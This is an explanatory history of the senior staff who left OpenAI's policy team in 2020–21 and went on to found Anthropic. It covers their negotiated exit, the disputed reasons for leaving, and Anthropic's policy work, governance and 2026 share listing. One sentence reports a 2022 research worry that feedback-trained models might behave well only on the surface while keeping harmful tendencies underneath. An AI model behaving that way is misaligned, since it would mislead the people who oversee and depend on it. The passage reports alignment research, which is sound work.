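# The 2020–21 departures from OpenAI's policy team and the founding of Anthropic

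## Who left OpenAI's policy team, and how did the departures unfold?

In December 2020, seven senior OpenAI employees resigned together to found Anthropic, and more colleagues joined them in the first months of 2021. Most of the group were technical researchers who had worked on OpenAI's language models, but three had worked on policy: Jack Clark, the policy director; Daniela Amodei, the executive in charge of safety and policy; and Amanda Askell, a researcher on the policy team.

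Anthropic and OpenAI have since become direct competitors. Tech Brew (2026) reported that they released rival models less than an hour apart in February 2026. Many of the people with inside knowledge of the split therefore have a stake in one company or the other.

### OpenAI in 2020

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and to make sure that it benefits humanity. Training large models proved very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to raise money. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, which for the earliest investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the whole structure. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

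In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then its most powerful language model. Soon afterward, according to a year-end notice (OpenAI 2020), it launched its first commercial product, an API through which outside developers could send text to the model and receive text back without holding a copy of it. OpenAI, a research laboratory, now had customers to serve, and the API let it cut off those who abused the model.

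### What the policy team did

The policy team studied how people might misuse OpenAI's models and how the models might affect society, advised the company on releases, and spoke to governments. This work included both policy research, the study of the risks, uses and governance of AI systems, and public policy, a company's dealings with governments and legislators. Clark did both. According to his biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research center where he was a fellow, he testified before the US House science committee on the ethical and societal implications of AI, and took part in events with Congress's audit office and the Army Cyber Institute.

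The team's best-known project was the staged release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a version with 124 million parameters first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, staff watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers who were testing the model.

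Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Clark, Askell and colleagues described GPT-2's release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next size down, which suggested that releasing it would add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detection tool recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the tool alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the caution worked or, as some outside critics believed, that GPT-2 had never been dangerous enough to withhold.

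*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, looked beyond OpenAI's own models and examined how competition affects safety. A company that spends extra months testing its system may lose the market to one that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to cut its testing short, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took care, a situation economists call a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when they have a lot to gain from joint caution, and when a company that does not cooperate gains little and does little harm to the others. They recommended joint research, more outside oversight of AI development, and stronger incentives to follow safety standards.

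Askell had presented similar ideas at Harvard that April, in a talk titled "Having our cake and eating it too," according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* page. Less than two years later she joined a new competitor to OpenAI, so the problem she had written about also applies to the split.

### Which posts OpenAI lost

Clark joined OpenAI in 2016, soon after it started, leaving a reporting job at Bloomberg against the advice of his editor, Alistair Barr. Barr (2025) recalled in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that Clark worked on strategy and communications before becoming policy director, and stayed for more than four years.

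Daniela Amodei ranked above him. She joined in 2018 and was an engineering manager, then vice president of people. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* lists her last post as "senior vice president of safety and policy", while Tech Brew lists it as "VP of safety and policy".

Humantic AI's profile *Amanda Askell* lists Askell as "Research Scientist (Policy)" from November 2018. She had come from a doctorate in philosophy. She also did technical work and, according to the Wikipedia entry *Amanda Askell*, co-authored the paper that introduced GPT-3.

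OpenAI lost the executive responsible for policy, the director who ran the policy work day to day, and one of the researchers who did it. At least one member of the team, Brundage, stayed.

Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and the best-known person to leave, was vice president of research and held no policy post. He set OpenAI's overall research direction and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* profile. Several teams working on long-term safety reported to him.

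### The negotiated exit

The journalist Kevin Roose published the most detailed account of how the group left in The Atlantic in September 2026, ahead of his book *The AGI Chronicles*. Two Chinese articles summarize it: 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), from the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI in English). According to 量子位, Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs. That is a strong basis, but the summaries are second-hand and differ on one important point.

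Both describe a departure that the group had planned for months. During 2020, while Dario Amodei was negotiating with Altman over conditions for staying, the seven future founders kept a private Slack channel named "BATNA," short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement." There they discussed which researchers to bring along, where to find money and how many specialized chips they would need. When the talks with Altman failed, they hired lawyers and began to negotiate their exit, which they called "the Divorce."

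The summaries agree that OpenAI gave the group a few weeks to invite OpenAI employees to the new company, and that Anthropic was not to poach any more of them for a year after that. According to 龙, the deal also let the group take some internal research documents, and both sides signed a promise not to disparage each other in public. 量子位 mentions documents and disparagement only as questions that the two sides discussed, so the recruitment terms are better supported than the other two.

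The non-disparagement term matters most for the historical record. If both sides did sign a promise not to disparage each other, their friendly public statements and lack of public criticism in the following months are weak evidence of how they felt about each other.

### December 2020 and January 2021

OpenAI's staff learned of the departures at a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. According to both summaries of Roose's account, Dario Amodei and six others announced there that they were resigning. 龙 adds that Altman opened the meeting and then handed over to Amodei, who said the group would found an AI organization focused on safety. Employees filled the chat window with shocked messages, wondering who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. In both summaries, Clark typed "I love you all," and then all seven screens went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting,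 shut down their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

The sudden loss of access does not prove that the parting was hostile. Companies often cut off access at once when employees leave for a competitor, and the two sides had already been bargaining for weeks. A few hours later, the seven held the first video call of their new venture. They were in high spirits, by 龙's account, though they had no computers, chips or data.

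OpenAI gave a much gentler account when it announced the departure on December 29. It quoted Dario Amodei as thanking Altman and everyone else at the staff meeting and telling them that "it's incumbent on all of us in this space to work together." Altman returned the good wishes and said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship. Both versions of the meeting could be accurate, since OpenAI had good reason to quote the friendly remarks without mentioning the locked laptops.

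The notice named only one departing employee, Dario Amodei. It described the others as "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" who were planning a project with him, which they had told OpenAI would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." It did not mention that the company had also lost its policy director and the executive above him.

Clark and Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, announced on Twitter that they were leaving too, as a commenter noted in the online forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. In *Import AI 230*, the January 4, 2021, issue of his weekly newsletter, Clark (2021) wrote that he had moved on to work on "something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he could say much about it. He said he would keep researching how to assess AI systems and working on AI policy "at a range of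 organizations." One of these was Stanford University, where he co-chaired the AI Index, an annual report that tracks progress in the field.

### The founders and those who followed

Outsiders had to piece together the rest of the list. At the end of January 2021, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021), in *January 2021 News*, named eight people who had left OpenAI, most of them for an unspecified new entity. Not everyone who quit that winter was part of the same group. Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, both on Gwern's list, went to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, also on the list, had led work at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions and later founded a separate nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Commenters in the forum thread added Jacob Jackson, who had left for a project of his own.

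Another commenter in the thread looked up LinkedIn profiles and found that Daniela Amodei had left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Askell in February. Humantic AI also lists February for Askell's departure, and both it and Wikipedia list March 2021 as her start at Anthropic. These sources may not be independent, because profile sites often copy from LinkedIn. But Askell's LinkedIn profile is her own account of her career, and nothing contradicts the February date.

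The number of founders is better documented. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators in October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic counts seven co-founders, the two Amodeis and five others. Askell is not one of the seven. All of them left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership for the news site The Information.

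| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Role at Anthropic | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Co-founder | OpenAI |
| Daniela Amodei | Executive over safety and policy | December 2020 | Co-founder | *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 | Co-founder | 龙 |
| Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Research | By the end of 2020 | Co-founders | Palazzolo |
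| Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | Research | By the end of January 2021 | Early employees | Gwern |
| Nicholas Joseph | Research | January 2021 | Early employee | *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | Early employee | Humantic AI |

Estimates of the group's size vary, mostly because people counted at different times. OpenAI wrote of "a handful" in December 2020, when the seven founders had resigned but recruiting had barely begun. Five years later, Tech Brew put the group at roughly 14 senior researchers, which presumably includes people who followed in the next weeks or months. The table has 11 names and is probably incomplete. Gwern's list and the forum thread both omit even Kaplan, a founder and physics professor who led OpenAI's research on how models improve as they grow.

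The departures of early 2021 fit the recruiting window that Roose describes. If it opened at the December meeting and lasted a few weeks, Joseph's departure would fall within it. Askell left later, in February, but she could have accepted an offer in January and then worked out her notice.

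## Why did they leave?

Dario Amodei has given most of the public explanations for the split, and they have grown more critical of OpenAI. In 2022 he and his sister Daniela said they had wanted to do focused research on AI safety. By 2025 he was saying that the leaders he had worked for were not sincere. Journalists have since reported disputes at OpenAI that support both explanations. They have also reported a long struggle over power and credit, which the Amodeis left out of their interviews.

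### How the public explanations changed

OpenAI gave the first explanation in its December 2020 notice, saying that the people leaving wanted to do more research and less product development. It did not suggest that there had been a quarrel, and it quoted Altman as saying that the company's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety," had never been stronger.

A 2021 news report, quoted in Matuschak's research notes *Anthropic AI*, gave a different explanation. In it, two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.

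The Amodeis gave their own account on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela said the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed about AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety." He expected AI to keep improving as models got larger, so he thought safety researchers should work on large models too. He said the group had been making this bet inside a larger organization and wanted an organization that could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. Neither criticized OpenAI's leaders, though a non-disparagement agreement may have kept them from doing so.

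Dario said much the same in a July 2023 interview, on which Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) is based. He added that the founders "really trusted each other," but did not say whether they trusted anyone else at OpenAI.

In 2024 Dario Amodei rejected two popular explanations for the departures, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said it was false that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or opposed selling AI, and that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting." He thought that arguing with a boss about this was unproductive and that it was better to start a company, run it well and let others copy it.

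Amodei was blunter in July 2025 on the Big Technology Podcast, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said that companies he had worked for told recruits a story about making the world better, and that over the years he had concluded the story "was not sincere." The host, Alex Kantrowitz, took this to mean OpenAI and objected that Amodei had seemed well placed to make its models safe, since he had run the GPT-3 project and for a time had used half of the company's computing power. Amodei replied that training the models had not given him control over when OpenAI released them, how it governed itself or what it told the public. Its leaders made those decisions, so it mattered whether they were honest.

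By June 2026 he had narrowed his explanation to vision and trust. Business Today reported that he asked Bloomberg's Emily Chang why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them."

In all his interviews, Amodei says the founders wanted an organization whose decisions they could shape from the top. He openly expressed distrust of OpenAI's leaders only later, but there is evidence that he felt it before he left. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker that drew on Amodei's private notes. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* reprints many passages, including Amodei's conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." According to 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's reporting, while still at OpenAI, Amodei began to record moments when he thought Altman had misled him. If so, he already distrusted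 Altman before the companies became rivals but kept it private.

The notes are still one side's record of a conflict. Farrow and Marantz found some support for them in a second set of memos, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled before the board briefly fired Altman in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) pointed out that Amodei and Sutskever both later founded AI companies of their own. But the two were never close, and Amodei had earlier opposed Sutskever's leadership, so Sutskever had little reason to take his side. Neither the notes nor the memos contain decisive proof. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found an accumulation of small incidents and no single "smoking gun."

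### What Clark and Askell have said

These are mostly Dario Amodei's reasons, and the members of the policy team may have had others. A limited search found no public statement by Jack Clark or Amanda Askell explaining why they left. It also found no testimony about the departures in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins.

Clark announced his move in his January 2021 newsletter but gave no reason. In a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, described by Entrepreneur, he recalled trying to interview Dario Amodei at a conference in 2015, when Clark was still a reporter. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, lists Clark and Chris Olah among the OpenAI employees who feared "industrial capture," meaning that OpenAI would come to monopolize AI. This is a second-hand claim about Clark's views, not a statement of why he resigned,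 though the worry is plausible for a policy director.

Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy, gave the same research-based reason for leaving as her brother, Dario. He said in the 2022 interview that some founders were especially interested in policy, but he did not say that a policy dispute had driven any of them out. Clark, however, has talked to reporters about one such dispute.

### The countries plan

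In the fall of 2017, Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the company needed money. Dario Amodei had recently hired an ethics and policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave the leadership a presentation on how OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. The presentation gave Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments.

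According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Amodei asked Brockman which governments he had in mind. Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so that the sale would not destabilize the world order. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

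Clark told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding." Clark said the plan made withholding money "kind of dangerous." In a prisoner's dilemma, each party acts to protect itself and all of them end up worse off. Every government might prefer that nobody paid OpenAI, but one that refused while its rivals paid could be left without the most powerful technology in the world, so each would feel forced to pay.

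According to 龙, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies because of its importance to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them first and use the money to build it. In a December 2017 email to both men and other executives, Amodei objected that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

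OpenAI disputes much of this. It called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said people had only "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Marantz told WNYC Studios that one defense he heard was that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to governments, not selling it. Brockman has said he was not serious.

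According to these replies, OpenAI's leaders did discuss sharing AGI with governments, but no one seriously planned a sale. The evidence favors the critics on whether a sale was seriously planned. Five people described the plan to Roose. Farrow and Marantz reviewed documents from the time, and executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Clark and Amodei now compete with OpenAI, so there is reason for caution about their recollections, but Amodei wrote his email three years before Anthropic existed.

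The accounts also differ on why OpenAI dropped the idea. In the passages that thezvi reprints, OpenAI abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting, and Hedley says that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war. In 龙's version, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested. Both could be partly true, if the protests stopped the active discussions and Microsoft's investment in 2019 removed the need to revive them. If objections from staff worked, as they did in The New Yorker's version, employees who saw that happen would have had some reason to stay and keep objecting.

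Dario Amodei and Clark stayed for three more years, and Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, after the dispute. The countries plan may have damaged Dario's trust in Brockman and Sutskever, but it cannot by itself explain why anyone left in 2020.

### The Microsoft deal

In its charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious and close to building AGI first. This merge-and-assist commitment is meant to prevent a final race in which both sides neglect safety. OpenAI would most likely carry it out through a merger, so an investor with the power to block mergers could make the promise worthless.

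While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this commitment at the top. Altman agreed to it, according to the New Yorker passages quoted in thezvi. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and had a colleague confirm it. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

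龙 gives a different account, in which Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term he wanted. Amodei believed that Altman had either given it up to close the deal quickly or never asked for it, and had then lied about it. Altman may have done what each account describes, at different times. The difference affects how much blame he deserves, because reporting a lost negotiation is better than denying what is in the contract.

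In both versions, Amodei objected to a particular term and to what Altman told him about it. This fits Amodei's 2024 statement that the Microsoft deal was not why the group left, and that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. It also fits the 2021 news report, whose sources said only that the split followed disagreements about direction after the investment. It is harder to reconcile with 龙's claim that Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI at all, since he helped sell GPT-3.

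### GPT-3 and the release veto

The next disputes concerned access to GPT-3, a subject close to the policy team's work on releases and misuse. During the model's private test in 2020, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Amodei later said that he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. The account includes no reply from Altman, and the discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, such as the first list being out of date.

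The same year, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and proposed letting him into the private test. West was behaving erratically in public at the time, and Clark, the policy director, blocked the idea. This is the clearest example of Clark's influence in 2020, because the proposal came from the chief executive. He did so by objecting, not by invoking a rule that gave safety or policy staff the final say.

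According to 龙, Amodei asked in his last negotiations with Altman that the safety team be able to veto new product releases, as one of his conditions for staying. He expected Altman to refuse and hoped the demand would push him toward a compromise. Hagey and Jin write that when Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

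Amodei could easily have asked for everything on both lists, even though one is about safety and the other is mostly about authority. A safety veto and a research head who answered only to the board would both take power from the chief executive. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, had a seat on the board. A skeptic could therefore see the conditions as a bid for control, while Amodei could argue that safety rules mean little if a leader he distrusts can overrule them.

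In his final weeks he also wrote a long memo contrasting two kinds of AI company. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He called OpenAI a market company and recommended a mix of 75% public good and 25% market. The memo supports OpenAI's original explanation. The founders did want more research and less product work, even if that was not all they wanted.

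### The struggle over power and credit

Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, offer the most detailed rival explanation. They accept that safety concerns played a part but argue that the departures also came from personal wounds and "jockeying over more classic corporate issues such as power and credit."

Much of the conflict centered on Brockman. In 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had promised Brockman and Sutskever that they could remove Altman as chief executive. All three parties to this pact confirmed it to The New Yorker, although Brockman called it informal.

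Later, Brockman wanted to join the project developing the GPT models. Dario refused, and Daniela, who was leading the project with researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario then listed reasons to exclude Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified to find his preferences used in a fight between executives.

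Other complaints were unrelated to safety. Dario Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. It annoyed him that Brockman, who had done less work on the charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet former President Barack Obama and had not told him. When Amodei became vice president of research in late 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to "denigrate" projects that others wanted to pursue.

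The truce lasted a few months. Altman then summoned both Amodeis to a meeting and said they were scheming against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela brought in that executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having made the claim, and the Amodeis shouted at him. Hagey and Jin give an account similar to The New Yorker's, which relies partly on Dario's notes. Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the two only of "political behavior."

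By March 2020 the executives were writing formal reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who saw the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair." Daniela rebutted it point by point. By the time she left, she was the executive in charge of safety and policy. Creating processes is a large part of such a job, so she may have seen hers as ordinary caution.

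Some employees shared Brockman's view. A former colleague told Roose that Dario would declare a course of action morally right "because of safety," which ended any argument and irritated people on other teams. According to 龙, OpenAI employees privately call the Amodeis power-hungry people who like to display their virtue and who warn about the AI race while speeding it up. These critics work for a direct competitor, but their complaint about how Dario argued is specific and believable.

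Brockman also sees a difference of principle. In early 2016, before either Amodei worked at OpenAI, he argued with Dario and Karnofsky about whom to warn about advanced AI. Brockman wanted to tell the whole American public, while Dario thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know, and years later he saw the argument as an early sign of how OpenAI and Anthropic would differ.

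Some journalists give personal conflict less weight. Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, published the Japanese article *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？* (ハオ, 2026). Its introduction attributes Dario's exit to a deep-rooted conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations are compatible. A person can want to do safety research, distrust his boss and resent a colleague at once, and at OpenAI each problem made the others worse. Who controlled releases was a question of both safety and power. Personal quarrels could also have led people to leave over policy disagreements that the two sides might otherwise have settled.

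The factual disputes over whether OpenAI's leaders seriously considered selling AGI to governments, and whether Altman denied that Microsoft could block mergers, are harder to resolve. Failing to remember a conversation is not the same as denying it, so Amodei's account of the second dispute is not directly rebutted. However, there is no published confirmation from the colleague Amodei called in.

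The strongest versions of each side's story also contradict each other. If Dario Amodei used safety mainly as a pretext for gaining power, it is hard to explain why he put the merge-and-assist commitment at the top of his demands. That promise could one day have required OpenAI to give up the race and help a competitor, and its executives would have lost much of their power. But his anger over a meeting with Obama is just as hard to explain if he cared only about safety.

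## What did they set up in 2021, and what place did policy work have in it?

The people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in early 2021 as a for-profit research company, and its first public plans hardly mentioned policy. Jack Clark, one of the seven co-founders, kept working on AI policy and advising governments. Amanda Askell, an early employee, moved from policy research to training models. By late 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and was listed on the Nasdaq.

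### The legal form

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

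The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these. Directors could delay a profitable model for safety reasons and cite the public purpose if shareholders complained, but they could also release a risky model and still meet their duty, as long as they had honestly weighed the risks. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the public purpose is supposed to benefit all of humanity.

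Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no controlling nonprofit board and no limit on investors' returns. It later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can now elect most of its board.

### The launch and the first $124 million

Anthropic introduced itself to the public on May 28, 2021, when it announced it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the funding round. The other named investors were James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

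Tallinn and Moskovitz were already major donors to work on AI risk, so they probably had reasons to invest besides profit. Moskovitz was also connected to the founders, because he was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran.

Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on developing large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust, meaning that people can direct them, understand how they work and rely on them in unfamiliar situations. Dario Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term," which matched what the group had told OpenAI in December. He did not rule out selling products later, and he spoke of deploying systems "in a way that benefits people."

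The announcement did not mention governments or regulation, and the company was recruiting researchers, engineers and operations staff. The announcement listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3 and work on learning from human preferences, but left out the staged release of GPT-2. The listed work closest to policy research was "AI & Compute," an analysis of how quickly the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) also described Anthropic as a safety and research company, although one of its two leaders had run safety and policy at OpenAI.

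### Clark's proposal to measure AI

Clark soon returned to policy. In August 2021, he and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a proposal titled *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They argued that governments were struggling to govern AI partly because they knew too little about it, and that companies could put harmful systems on the market before officials understood what the systems did.

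Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI systems regularly, much as they measure inflation or road traffic. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 a US standards agency tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large differences between demographic groups. These were occasional audits, whereas Whittlestone and Clark proposed continuous testing, which would show whether systems were improving and give companies a reason to fix them.

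The proposal limited governments to testing products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. This limit made the proposal easier for AI companies, including Clark's own, to accept. It would also have left officials unable to examine a model before its release, when OpenAI's policy team had done much of its work on GPT-2.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, new AI systems would surprise lawmakers, who would respond with hurried and poorly informed laws. They also predicted that private companies would fund their own measurement schemes, designed around "narrow commercial interests."

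Clark had some opportunity to press this case from inside government. According to *About*, the biography on his website, he was one of the first members of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and served on it from 2021 to 2024. The biography gives his title at Anthropic as head of policy, a post he held until March 2026. The 2021 proposal lists his employer but not his title.

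### Askell's move into model training

Askell, who had studied how to release models that people might misuse while she was at OpenAI, worked at Anthropic on how a model should behave. She was the first author of *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), which proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these criteria because they are simple and memorable, and acknowledged that they can conflict. For example, an assistant cannot be both helpful to a user who wants to hurt someone and harmless to others.

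One experiment tested whether a prompt could make a model meet the criteria better. The prompt was a set of sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant, placed before the user's text. The researchers checked how often the model favored the better of two responses. The prompt significantly improved the scores without any change to the model.

They also looked for an "alignment tax," a loss of ability that comes from making a model behave better. Large models showed little or no loss on tests that included writing short computer programs. This result bears on the collective action problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had described in 2019, because competition is less of an obstacle to safety if making a model safer barely reduces its ability.

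Anthropic next trained models on people's judgments of which responses were better. Its researchers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that large models trained this way did better than versions without this training on almost every test of ability. But they worried that the training might make models behave well only "on the surface," with harmful tendencies still underneath. The trained models' gender biases, for instance, closely tracked those of the original models.

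Askell later became the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses to train them. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document mostly gives Claude reasons for behaving in certain ways, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Askell's writing now helps determine what a model is like, whereas a policy researcher at OpenAI could advise on when to release one.

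### Policy research beside model training

Clark and Askell worked together on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) with Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez and other colleagues at Anthropic, including Daniela Amodei and several of the researchers who had built GPT-3.

The paper starts from the finding that as developers use more data and computing power, a model gets better at predicting text at a steady rate they can forecast. They are much less able to forecast which specific abilities the model will gain. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 usually failed at adding three-digit numbers, but the largest got about 80% right.

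Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that this combination creates a policy problem. The steady improvement encourages companies to invest in larger models, because they can be fairly sure of getting a better product. Because of the surprises, neither companies nor governments know in advance what harm the product could do. To make this argument, the policy researchers needed to understand how training works, and at Anthropic they could ask the colleagues who did it. They were also studying the risks of a technology that their employer planned to sell.

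Anthropic put this kind of research under Clark on March 11, 2026, when he became head of public benefit and leader of the new Anthropic Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute combined three existing teams, which test the limits of the company's models, study how people use them and track their effects on the economy. One of its first recruits, Zoë Hitzig, had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI.

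The company's stated reason was urgency. Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" in AI over the next two years and said it wanted to tell the world what it was learning. At the same time, Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over public policy, which includes export controls and safety rules. In August, while it was in conflict with the Pentagon, the company appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

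Clark had done both policy research and public policy at OpenAI, and Anthropic now put the two under separate leaders. This could protect the research from the company's lobbying needs. However, the institute is also a company-funded project to measure the effects of AI, which is close to what Clark warned about in 2021. It has promised to report candidly, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does, because it has information that none of them have.

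### From research company to Nasdaq

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, according to *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

The seven co-founders kept control of most shareholder votes. A company that they own together holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to any profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how it works:

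- Anthropic cannot weaken the special share by issuing more stock.
- If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders.
- The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could do so without losing control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of the board, so the special share does not give the founders that power. Clark, unlike Askell, has a say in how the founders vote.

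This arrangement protects the founders from investors who might want faster growth and less caution, but it also means that the public has to trust the founders. Dario Amodei has said that his position at OpenAI gave him too little influence over its leaders' decisions, and people who buy Anthropic's shares have much less influence over Anthropic than he had over OpenAI.

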